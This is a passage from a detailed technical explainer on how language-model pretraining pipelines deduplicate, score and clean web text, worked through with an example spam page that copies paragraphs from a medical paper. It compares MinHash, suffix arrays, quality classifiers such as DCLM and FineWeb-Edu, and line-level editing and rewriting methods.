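For abstracts, each 850-word page has 846 sequences, 696 shared with the other page and 150 of its own, so s = 696/996, or about 0.70. All eight numbers in a band agree with probability 0.7^8 = 0.058, so the chance that none of the 14 bands agrees is 0.942^14, or about 44%. MinHash is more reliable for whole papers because the site's own text is a smaller share of the page.

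The example page has 996 sequences and the paper has 5,996. If the ten paragraphs form one continuous passage, the two share 696 sequences, so s = 696/6,296, or about 0.11, and the match probability is roughly three in ten million.

Weaving, or inserting spam terms into copied sentences, can hide even a complete copy from duplicate removal. Suppose a spammer copies a whole paper and inserts one word after every ten. Each insertion breaks four of the original five-word sequences and creates five new ones. Six of every ten original sequences survive, so the similarity is s = 6/(10 + 5) = 0.4. With its settings, FineWeb would match the copy to the original less than 1% of the time.

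These probabilities also depend on the developer comparing the two documents. FineWeb's final version deduplicates each crawl separately, so an original crawled in one month and a mirror crawled in another both stay. *Olmo 3* describes splitting the web collection into 32 shards and running MinHash within each. If documents are assigned to shards at random, two copies end up in the same shard only about 3% of the time.

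### Resemblance and containment

The example page fails to match because Jaccard similarity measures whether two documents are roughly the same. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, called this quantity resemblance and distinguished it from containment, which measures how much of one document appears inside another. The containment of A in B is

c(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

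The example page's containment in the paper is 696/996, or 0.70, while the paper's containment in the page is 0.12. Their resemblance is only 0.11, mostly because the documents differ so much in length. Even if all 1,000 words on the page came from the paper, the resemblance would be 0.17, and MinHash would still almost never match the two.

Developers use resemblance anyway because it is easier to compute. Broder showed that a fixed-size sample from each document is enough to estimate it, and the band method depends on two documents' smallest hash values matching with probability s, their resemblance. Lowering the resemblance threshold is a poor substitute for measuring containment because it would also remove mostly original documents that share a little text.

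Containment is practical when one side of the comparison is small. Reflection uses it to keep test questions out of Beam's training data, removing any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-word sequences in a test item, however long the document is.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, gives some idea of how much copied text a resemblance test misses. After MinHash had removed near copies, 180 of 2,944 sampled documents (about 6%) were still at least half contained in the training text. These documents are mostly old books and reprints, so the rate for web pages could be very different.

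A containment test would be useful for finding partly copied pages, so that another filter could examine the remaining text. It would also help a developer who had removed a hazardous paper find surviving fragments. It couldn't identify spam by itself, because a legitimate repository page that shows only an abstract has a containment near 1 in the full paper.

### Removing copied passages

Substring deduplication looks for repeated passages instead of similar documents. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) introduced the best-known version, which uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the list, so a program can find all repeated passages in one pass. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) gives the minimum length for a repeated passage as 50 tokens, and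 *Olmo 3* uses 500 bytes.

The method can find the example page's medical text because its 700 consecutive words far exceed either minimum. But if the spammer puts search phrases between the paragraphs, the longest match is one 70-word paragraph. At six letters and a space per word, that is 490 bytes, just under the *Olmo 3* minimum. A spam term after every ten words would keep every match below both minimums.

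Repeated passages are much more common than near-duplicate documents. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that, in a large multilingual collection, a check for near-duplicates flagged 0.7% of documents on average. Substring deduplication of the documents over 6,000 characters then found that 21.67% of the data (in bytes) was duplicated.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found something similar at Tencent. After MinHash deduplication, only 54.2% of the text they analysed was in lines that occurred once. Lines with two to four copies made up another 21.8%. In the samples they read, the most frequent duplicates were mainly templates and adverts, while the rarer ones included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted text. A passage copied from a paper onto one spam page would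 be among the rarer duplicates.

That makes it hard to catch, because a suffix array for a whole web corpus takes too much computation and developers again work in shards. Wang and colleagues show that if C copies go at random into N shards, a given copy is alone in its shard with probability

(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

*Olmo 3* splits the data into 57 shards for this step. If a passage has two copies, the original and the one on the spam page, they land in different shards about 98% of the time, so the program doesn't detect the repetition. The passage would need about 40 copies before a given copy had an even chance of sharing a shard with another.

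Wang and colleagues avoid shards by splitting documents at line breaks and sentence ends, hashing the pieces, and counting each hash across the whole corpus. They keep more copies of short or rare pieces than of long or frequent ones. Their formula keeps both copies of any piece under 512 characters that occurs only twice, so it probably wouldn't remove the example page's paragraphs.

Deduplication can do harm even when it correctly finds a match. In many suffix-array pipelines, as Wang and colleagues model them, the program deletes a repeated passage from every document in the shard that contains it. The example page would be reduced to 300 words of adult phrases, and the paper would lose 700 words of medicine. *Olmo 3* keeps at least one copy, but if that copy is on the spam page, the paper still loses the passage. If the copy in the paper survives, the leftover spam is easier to recognise,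 but *Olmo 3* applies its heuristic filters before deduplication, so the page doesn't go through them again.

Deduplication has a modest effect on general ability. Wang and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The models scored 51.89 without further deduplication, 51.51 with MinHash, 52.79 with MinHash and suffix arrays, and 52.90 with MinHash and the new method. The last two scores are too close to rank. Each model was trained on only 295 billion tokens from a source of 6.28 trillion, so even the training data without further deduplication would have contained relatively few repeats. A longer training run might show a larger benefit.

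### Which copy survives

If a spammer copies the whole paper and adds the 300 words of search phrases at the end, the page's resemblance to the original is 0.95. MinHash will almost certainly match the two if it compares them. The developer keeps one copy, and published pipelines differ in how they choose it.

| Pipeline | Copy it keeps |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | one at random |
| *Olmo 3*, web pages | the one with the latest crawl date |
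| *Wieszcz-XIX* | the longest |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | the longest |
| *K2-V2* | a curated copy over a web copy, then the newer one |
| Beam | the one from the higher-priority source or of better quality |

Keeping the longest copy is the worst rule for this case, because the added spam makes that copy longer. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), on a corpus of Somali web pages, and *Wieszcz-XIX* both use this rule. A longer copy is less likely to be cut short, but on the open web it may be longer only because a spammer added text. Keeping the most recently crawled copy has less predictable results. A recent spam page would replace an original that the crawler hadn't visited lately, but an archive that the crawler visits every month might have the newest copy.

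*K2-V2* (2025) describes the method that best protects papers in known collections. Its developers deduplicated 99 Common Crawl snapshots together with curated sources, including PubMed Central and arXiv, and preferred the curated copy. This method requires comparing the sources with each other, but *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that most developers deduplicate each source separately, which leaves any overlap between sources in place. A developer who does this could add a clean archive of papers and still train on the spam copies.

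For CuraWeb, Meituan's web corpus, Li and colleagues compare pages by meaning as well as wording, which could find copies that a spammer had reworded. They warn that a fixed cut-off removes specialised technical pages, because texts on a narrow subject share enough vocabulary to look like copies. Their method adds up penalties from several matches before it discards a page.

### FineWeb's experiment with global deduplication

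Removing more duplicates does not always give a better corpus. Penedo and colleagues first assumed it would, and ran MinHash across all 96 of their snapshots, starting with the newest and removing from each older snapshot whatever matched a newer one. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens out of roughly 36 trillion. They then trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of the result. It did little better than a model trained without deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

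To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained models on two parts of it:

- The kept data was the 31 billion tokens that had survived global deduplication.
- The removed data came from the 460 billion tokens that global deduplication had discarded. The researchers deduplicated these on their own, which left 171 billion.

The model trained on the removed data did better than the one trained on the kept data. The researchers looked at the text and found more adverts, badly formatted text and "incoherent lists of keywords" in the kept data. This finding concerns spam in general, and they don't report how much of it shared a page with good prose.

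This is probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so their old copies match newer ones. Spam pages often disappear quickly, and many contain machine-generated text that matches nothing else. Suppose a paper appears in 50 crawls, and ten spam pages with different excerpts from it appear in one crawl each. Deduplicating each crawl separately keeps all 50 copies of the paper and the ten spam pages, while global deduplication keeps the spam pages but only one copy of the paper.

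So global deduplication mostly reduces how often the good text appears, without necessarily deleting it altogether, and spam makes up more of what remains. The researchers also ran the experiment before adding C4's filters and their own, which might have removed some of the keyword lists.

Penedo and colleagues settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on the data matched those trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. They also tried adding four lighter kinds of global deduplication, including keeping one page per address and one copy of each line, but all four made the models worse.

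Later developers keep good text frequent in another way, by deliberately repeating documents. *Olmo 3* deduplicates aggressively and then repeats the documents that a quality classifier scores highly. *K2-V2* repeats documents according to how many copies they originally had. Repeating by quality seems safer for mixed pages, since spammers can easily create more copies, but this depends on the classifier giving those pages a low score.

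### How much copied scholarly text is there?

No one seems to have published a count of copied papers in a web corpus, whether on document-sharing sites, in repositories or on spam pages.

Reflection found that, once exact copies were gone, removing near-duplicates cut its STEM web pages from 6.91 trillion tokens to 3.99 trillion, a loss of 42.3%. General English pages lost more, at 53.4%. Both figures include repeated crawls of slightly changed pages, and the STEM group contains much more than papers.

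*Olmo 3* reports a far lower rate for PDFs. MinHash removed only 2.3% of 160 million documents, crawled mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. This suggests that near copies are fairly rare among PDFs on such sites, but the figure doesn't cover papers copied into ordinary web pages. It also excludes many mixed documents, because the developers had already dropped PDFs in which spam or SEO keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words.

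*Galactica* (2022), a paper on a language model for science, describes taking about 800,000 scientific pages and 50,000 academic PDFs from Common Crawl. The pages came from a list of 200 reputable sites and the PDFs from a list of academic domains, so the totals don't measure how many copies exist elsewhere.

A researcher could count pages that mix papers with other text directly, by indexing the word sequences in PubMed Central and measuring the share of each web page that appears there (its containment), as Reflection does with test questions. *K2-V2* lists 24 billion words from PubMed Central, compared with 3.5 trillion from Common Crawl, so the index would be large but much smaller than the web corpus. The researcher could then read the pages with a containment of around 0.3 to 0.9, where the remaining text would show whether they were reviews with long quotations, legitimate mirrors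 with large menus, or papers mixed with spam.

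## Classifiers that score a page's quality

Counting rules and deduplication rely on surface features of the text. Many developers then run a quality classifier and keep only the pages that score highly. The two best-known filters of this kind, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, each discard about 90% of the text they score.

A trained classifier can pick up differences in vocabulary and style that counting rules don't measure, so it is more likely to distinguish a medical paper from a list of adult search phrases. But the popular classifiers give each page a single score, even when the page mixes the two.

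### DCLM's word-based classifier

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, known as DCLM, for comparing ways to select training data. Everyone starts from the same Common Crawl text and trains models with the same recipe, so differences between the models come from the selected data. The researchers tested seven selection methods on top of RefinedWeb's rules and scored each by its average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

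Models trained on pages selected with fastText, one of the simplest methods, scored highest, at 30.2. FastText classifies text by its words. Models trained on pages filtered only by RefinedWeb's rules scored 27.5, and selecting pages by asking a language model whether each one was helpful gave 28.6. Selecting pages by PageRank, which rates a page by the links that point to it, gave 26.1, so links seem to be a poor guide to good training text.

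fastText works in three steps:

1. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers learned in training) for every word on the page and, in DCLM's version, for every pair of neighbouring words.
2. It averages these vectors over the page.
3. It turns the average into a probability that the page belongs to the "good" class.

The average is a linear operation, so this amounts to giving each word or pair i a score a_i of its own. The page's score is then

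P(good) = σ( (1/n) Σ a_i ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and n is the number of words and pairs. A word's position on the page makes no difference, and word order matters only between neighbours.

A page's score depends on the classifier's training examples, about 200,000 in each of two classes. The good examples were instructions with answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other class was a random sample of pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. So the classifier learned to separate helpful answers from ordinary web pages, without any examples labelled as spam. An adult phrase lowers a page's score only if its words are more typical of the ordinary pages than of the good examples.

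The choice of examples for the good class made a large difference. With larger models, instruction-style examples gave a score of 41.0, while Wikipedia gave 35.7. Keeping the top 10% of pages also worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate the educational value of 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small model to predict the ratings. It consists of an embedding model, which is a small transformer that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a final layer that turns those numbers into a score. They trained only the final layer.

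They rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with at least 3. At that threshold, the small model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 82% on pages held back from training. That F1 score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, not human ratings.

The prompt told Llama to build up the rating one point at a time:

- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also contains adverts.
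- The second is for a page that deals with education but may mix it with other material or be badly organised.
- The third is for a coherent page that suits school use. It may contain some extraneous information, or ideas too complex for young pupils.
- The fourth is for a clear, consistent page with very little irrelevant material and nothing too advanced.
- The fifth is for an outstanding page with no complex or non-educational content.

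Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts. The prompt doesn't mention arXiv or include an instruction to reject technical text, so a clean medical paper could score the three points it needs but is unlikely to score five.

Taken literally, the prompt is fairly strict about mixed pages. A page can contain adverts and still score one point, or mixed material and still score two, but a page with 300 words of adult phrases is unlikely to count as coherent and suitable for schools, as a higher score requires. If Llama rated the whole example page, it would probably give it one or two points, and the filter would remove the page.

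The small model doesn't process all of a long page, however. In the Hugging Face discussion *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a user called divonysus asked what happens to long pages. The developers replied that they cut each page to the model's context length, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. They gave no figure, but the sample code for NVIDIA's *nemocurator-fineweb-nemotron-4-edu-classifier*, which uses the same embedding model, sets a limit of 512 tokens.

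At a typical rate of four tokens per three English words, 512 tokens are about 384 words. Medical terms often take several tokens each, so the word count would be lower for a paper. The score of the 1,000-word example page would depend on little more than its first third, and the score of a 6,000-word paper would depend on roughly its abstract and the start of its introduction.

### Nemotron-CC's ensemble

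DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's select mostly different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a single crawl, in which 11.4 million pages got a high rating from at least one of them. Only 10.1% of these pages got a high rating from both. Another 35.4% got one only from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and 54.4% only from DCLM's.

The NVIDIA researchers concluded that each classifier misses a lot of good text, so they combined three: DCLM's classifier and two of their own, built like FineWeb-Edu's but trained on ratings from two other language models. Each classifier ranks all pages and sorts them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, with the best 5% in group 19. A page's final group is the highest of the three it receives.

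To find out how useful each group was, the team continued training a partly trained model with that group as 34% of the data, then tested it on nine tasks. They then merged the groups into five quality levels. Group 19 became "high", group 18 "medium-high" and groups 12 to 17 "medium".

The ensemble labelled 25% of the tokens as high quality, while its three members each labelled 9 to 14%. Models trained on the ensemble's larger selection did at least as well, averaging 59.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on the members' selections.

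Taking the highest of the three classifiers' scores is risky for mixed pages because a page needs to do well on only one. If each classifier wrongly gave a bad page a high score 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would do so 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time. The real figure should be lower because the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since two of the classifiers share an embedding model and learned from ratings of the same pages.

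In Su and colleagues' pipeline, a high score also exempts a page from the counting rules. They found that their traditional filters, which included these rules, removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, and they now apply the filters only to pages with low classifier scores. In a test of this approach, a model scored 57.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 54.1% when the filters applied to every page. That improvement is a good reason to relax the rules, but relaxing them removes a safeguard against spam. Version A of the example page fails Gopher's rules, but it would skip them in this pipeline if any of the three classifiers scored it highly enough.

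### The example page under the three designs

The scores in this part are invented, like the page itself, to show how the designs differ. Suppose that for DCLM's classifier the words and pairs in the medical paragraphs have an average score of +2, and those in the search phrases −3. The page's average is then

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5,

which gives a probability of 0.62. If the cut-off is 0.50, the page stays, even though each bad word counts for more than each good one. The average doesn't fall to zero until spam makes up 40% of the words, so the spammer could add another 16 ten-word phrases without losing the page's place in the corpus.

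Versions A and B get about the same score, because printing one phrase twice has the same effect on the average as printing two equally bad phrases. Weaving the 30 phrases into the middle of sentences would also make little difference, because each phrase would break only one of almost 700 pairs of neighbouring medical words.

The order of the text on the page matters most for a classifier with a fixed window. The 384-word window contains no spam if the medical paragraphs come first, but if the spam phrases come first, they fill 300 of the 384 words. The table adds invented ratings for both cases and the resulting groups in an ensemble, assuming that the ensemble's two rating-based classifiers agree.

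| Page | Word average (stays at 0.50) | Rating of first 384 words (stays at 2.5, which rounds to 3) | Highest group in ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical paragraphs only | 0.88 | 3.4 | 19 |
| Paragraphs first, phrases last | 0.62 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Phrases first, paragraphs last | 0.62 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Search phrases only | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2 |

With these numbers, all three designs reject a page of pure spam and accept the clean excerpt. The mixed page passes all three if the spam phrases come last. If they come first, the rating-based classifier rejects the page, but the ensemble still puts it in group 18 because of the word average. If the spam were spread evenly through the text, the window would contain about 30% spam, like the whole page, so the rating-based classifier would detect it more easily than spam at the end.

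Different invented scores could reverse some of these results. If the search phrases averaged −5 instead of −3, the word average would drop to 0.475 and the filter would remove the page. But whatever the scores, a classifier that reads only a fixed window misses the text outside it.

### Spam and academic writing before and after filtering

The best measurements of how the filters treat spam and scholarly text come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). Its tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each web page one of 24 topics (such as Health) and one of 24 formats (such as News Article). The team trained small classifiers to imitate a large language model's labels on sample pages, then used them to label 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been through RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication.

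The "Spam / Ads" format covers pages that consist mainly of spam, keyword stuffing or short adverts, or that have no apparent purpose. The "Academic Writing" format covers papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews. The team applied each quality filter to the same corpus and kept the 30 billion tokens with the highest scores.

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
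|---|---|---|---|
| Format: Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Format: Academic Writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Topic: Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Topic: Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Topic: Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Topic: Games, including gambling | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Both filters reduce the share of spam and raise the share of academic writing, but FineWeb-Edu's has a much larger effect on both. It also removes nearly all adult pages, while DCLM's slightly increases their share. That increase is consistent with DCLM's training, which contrasted helpful answers with ordinary pages and didn't specifically teach the classifier to reject adult text. DCLM's filter also raises the share of the Games topic, but this may be unrelated to casino spam because the topic includes video games and board games as well as gambling.

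A filter can raise a category's share of the corpus while removing most of the text in that category. Each filter kept 15% of the corpus, and the shares imply that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 3% of the tokens in spam pages and 54% of those in academic writing. DCLM's filter kept about 10% of the spam tokens and 27% of the academic ones. A developer who uses DCLM's filter alone therefore loses nearly three quarters of the academic writing on the web pages it scores, and would need to add papers from another source.

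The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the share of academic writing to 3.6 times its original level, even though its prompt asked Llama to focus on school-level knowledge. Similarly, Penedo and colleagues found that perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) on arXiv papers was 32.3 for a model trained on FineWeb and 23.4 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The prompt may have reduced the filter's preference for technical text, but it clearly didn't reverse it.

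None of these figures measures how many pages are mixed. WebOrganizer labels each page with only its most prominent format. It would probably label the example page as Academic Writing on the topic of Health, and both filters increase the shares of those two categories. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per page in future, which would make mixed pages easier to find.

### How much of the benefit comes from topic and format

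The table suggests that the filters may help mainly by changing the mixture of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues tested this by reproducing each filter's mixture with randomly chosen pages. If 5% of a filter's selection was academic writing about health, for example, they filled 5% of their own dataset with random pages from that category. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters and averaged the models' scores on nine tasks.

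| Training data | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random pages in the filter's mixture | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Pages chosen by the filter | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Share of the gain from the mixture alone | 84% | 35% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's average gain came from its preference for certain types of page. DCLM's classifier gained more from choosing particular pages within each type. On MMLU alone, the mix of page types accounted for 73% of FineWeb-Edu's gain and 56% of DCLM's.

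If a filter's benefit comes mostly from favouring health and academic writing, good benchmark results are weak evidence that it can tell a clean medical page from one with spam attached. The 84% figure describes benchmark gains, though, not the share of the filter's decisions that are based on topic. In another experiment, choosing pages within categories also helped. The researchers first found a mixture of categories that suited two of their benchmarks. Random pages in that mixture gave an average of 54.6, and pages chosen using FineWeb-Edu's scores gave 56.2.

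The best mixture also depends on the test. For MMLU, the researchers predicted that the best mixture would contain 16.8% academic writing and almost no spam or adult pages. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, they predicted 1.9% academic writing, 1.3% spam and 2.7% adult pages. They based these predictions on many very small models and warn that the results are sensitive to noise. The predictions show that a corpus tuned to one benchmark can be poor for another, but not that spam helps with common sense.

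A filter that favors certain topics also favors the people who write about them. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contains more about education, history and politics than FineWeb does, and less about business, entertainment and travel. In Wettig and colleagues' data, "about" pages on personal sites fell from 1.1% of the corpus to 0.2% under FineWeb-Edu's filter and 0.4% under DCLM's.

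According to Wettig and colleagues, *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure which topics, regions and occupations quality filters amplify or suppress. These effects are a reason not to treat a low score as proof of bad writing. They also mean that a spammer can gain from copying the right subject, because a page of medical text starts with an advantage over an honest page about travel.

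### Agreement with human judgement

Benchmark gains don't show whether a classifier ranks individual pages sensibly. Reflection tested this for its Beam model using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen good page scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

For example, suppose three good pages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two bad pages score 0.7 and 0.2. The good page scores higher in four of the six possible good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. AUC depends on the whole ranking, while a filter that keeps the top 10% depends mostly on the order near the top, so a classifier with a modest AUC can still be a useful filter.

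Reflection's main test set was small and deliberately hard. The team picked pages whose quality was beyond dispute but which were likely to fool a classifier, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It also used two easier tests. The first used a sample of ordinary web pages that a language model had labeled as worth keeping or not. The second compared the classifier's ranking of about 100 pages with another language model's ranking, using rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship).

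| Classifier | Hard pages, AUC | Ordinary pages, AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.017 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.517 | 0.664 | 0.371 |
| Reflection's labels with fastText | 0.746 | 0.850 | 0.687 |
| Reflection's own classifier | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.878 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier did barely better than chance on the hard pages. This may be partly because it scores educational value, which a well-written page can have very little of.

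Reflection's lead seems to come from both better labels and a better model. DCLM's classifier and the one in the third row both use fastText, so the gap between 0.648 and 0.746 comes mainly from the training examples. The last two classifiers learned from the same labels, so the gap between 0.746 and 0.913 comes from the design of the model.

But Reflection was testing its own tool, and the setup favoured it. Reflection chose the hard pages. In the test on ordinary pages, the correct answers came from the same language-model judge that had labelled the classifier's training data, so a classifier trained to imitate that judge was bound to do well. The judge agreed closely with the labels on the hard pages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). That makes the judge's labels more credible, but an outside test would be more convincing.

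A more basic objection is that a classifier could disagree with people about quality and still produce a better model. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality have only limited value for identifying good training data. Reflection accepted this and treated training experiments as its main test. It used each classifier to divide the same English web pages into quality levels, repeated the better levels more often, and trained a series of models. Models trained on the data ranked by DCLM's classifier would have needed 1.35 times as much computation to match the results of Reflection's own classifier on general web text. This supports Reflection's claim that its scores are useful for training, although Reflection also chose the text used to measure the results.

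None of this tests the classifiers on mixed pages specifically. Reflection's example of a hard case is good writing on a subject that looks bad, which is a different problem from good writing with spam beside it. A classifier that has learned not to penalize taboo vocabulary in well-written pages might even give a higher score to a medical paper surrounded by adult phrases.

### Do the filters find good text or remove bad text?

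People usually explain these classifiers by saying that they find web pages similar to a trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that this is only half right. They studied filters trained to separate a good reference set from ordinary web text, which is how DCLM's works. Such a classifier, if it were perfect, would give page x the score

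s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and on the web. (This form assumes equal numbers of training examples from each.) The score rises with the ratio of the two probabilities. A page can therefore score well by being typical of the reference set, or by being very untypical of the web.

Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of both the reference set and the web, while another makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The first kind scores 0.50 and the second 0.91, even though the first is four times as common in the reference set. A filter that kept only high-scoring pages would drop much of the kind of material the reference set contains.

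To test the idea, the researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus. With most reference sets, stricter filtering improved the models' answers to school science questions. With several sets, though, the models' predictions of the reference set itself improved at first and then got worse. For two of those sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

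The researchers then split one reference set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering made models better at predicting the top tenth but much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which resembled ordinary web text. In effect, the filter favored some of the reference text over the rest.

They also found that filtered web text can be better for training than the reference set used to select it. They took the top 20% of a web corpus as a new, very large reference set, then used it to select the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on the 20% selection answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, and one trained on the 1% selection answered 53.8%. This result is less surprising because the reference set also came from the web and the second selection was much stricter. It doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than carefully edited books or papers.

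Their account suggests that these filters should be good at removing common kinds of spam, which are frequent on the web and rare in a reference set. Mixed pages are harder because the spam lowers a page's score, while text copied from a specialised paper, which is unusual on the web, can raise it if the reference set contains similar text. DCLM's web examples had already passed RefinedWeb's rules, so they probably contained fewer crude keyword lists than the raw crawl. The classifier would therefore have had less chance to learn that such lists are bad.

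Nait Saada and colleagues question whether the scores measure quality at all. They propose that training on a cleaner dataset should make a model better even at predicting dirtier text, because clean data is easier to learn from. They first tested this by scrambling the word order in some documents. Models trained on less scrambled data were mostly better at predicting the more scrambled data too. The pattern disappeared when they used classifier scores to define quality. They conclude that the scores reflect style and subject, and that filtering by them matches the training data to the benchmarks.

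This definition of quality is debatable, because someone building a scientific corpus has little reason to care whether the model gets better at predicting adult search phrases. A filter could fail this test and still be useful. But the result is a good reason not to read a page's score of 0.62 as 62% clean. On the example page, that score would be an average across 700 words worth keeping and 300 worth deleting.

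## Cleaning or rewriting part of a page

Some developers clean a mixed page instead of keeping or dropping all of it. They use a language model to delete bad lines, write a short list of edits, or rewrite the text. All three methods take more computation than scoring the page with fastText, and rewriting can introduce new errors.

### Labelling each line

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, cleaned a sample of FineWeb with 10 billion tokens and 15 million pages. They had a large model label a few pages and trained a small one to imitate it:

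1. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled every line of 20,000 pages. It worked on up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, so it had some context. It could call a line clean or invent a label for what was wrong with it.
2. The model invented 547 labels. The researchers treated the rarest ones as clean and merged the rest into eight categories of bad line.
3. They trained a small classifier on the labelled lines, one line at a time and without context.
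4. The classifier gave every line in the sample a probability of being clean, and the researchers deleted lines below a threshold.

About 14% of the labelled lines fell into a bad category, even though FineWeb's counting rules had already filtered the text. Two people checked 726 lines and mostly agreed with the labels (average Cohen's kappa 0.70).

A threshold of 0.5 removed 8% of the data, and 0.9 removed 25%. The researchers trained five small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on each version and tested them on HellaSwag. Models trained on either cleaned version matched the best score from the uncleaned data in about a third fewer training steps. This is modest evidence, because the final accuracy was only 0.31 on a test where guessing gives 0.25, and the researchers didn't compare their method with deleting lines at random. They also don't give the cost of labelling.

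### Writing a list of edits

ProX, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Programming Every Example* (2024), uses a small model to write an editing program for each page. The model first decides whether to keep the page. It then goes through each remaining page in chunks and can write commands to remove a range of lines or replace a string. A Python program carries out the commands. The model writes line numbers instead of copying out the text, so its output is short. The researchers trained it on programs that Llama 3 wrote for sample pages.

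Researchers tested ProX by training 750-million-parameter models on about 26 billion tokens from the RedPajama-V2 web corpus. The average score on ten tasks was 42.1 with the original text, 42.8 with the best set of counting rules, 43.5 with ProX's page decisions alone, and 44.6 with its edits added. Running both stages on 60 billion tokens took about 192 hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), or 3.2 GPU hours per billion tokens.

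Even strong models often write faulty editing programs, so their programs are poor training data for smaller models. *RefineX* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a 72-billion-parameter model write the cleaned text itself. It then computes the smallest set of edits that turns the original into the cleaned version, and keeps only the deletions. A 0.6-billion-parameter model learned from about two million such examples. In the paper's test, also on RedPajama-V2, the average score was 41.6 for the original text, 42.4 with ProX's edits and 42.9 with RefineX's.

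Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, allowed replacements again and added a command to insert text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora, and the models trained on UltraX's edits had the highest average score for every corpus. On FineWeb, the average was 45.08 with the original text, 45.05 with ProX's edits and 46.14 with UltraX's. A version of UltraX that could only keep or drop whole pages scored 45.22, so most of the gain on this already filtered corpus came from changes inside pages.

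### Rewriting the page

Maini and colleagues published WRAP, the best-known rewriting method, in 2024. A language model paraphrases web pages in a chosen style, such as Wikipedia's, and developers train models on both the paraphrases and the original pages. According to Su and colleagues, Maini's team found that models with as few as 1.8 billion parameters could do the paraphrasing.

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues applied WRAP's Wikipedia prompt to pages in the lowest of their five quality levels. They cut each page into segments, had a 12-billion-parameter model paraphrase every segment, and joined the results. This turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens of new text.

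They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with the original low-quality pages and one with the paraphrases added. The paraphrases raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0, with the largest gain on a test of common sense, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The researchers suspect that rewriting may have introduced misinformation, but they didn't check the paraphrases for accuracy. A one-point drop in a single comparison could also be due to chance.

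### Combining the methods, and what they cost

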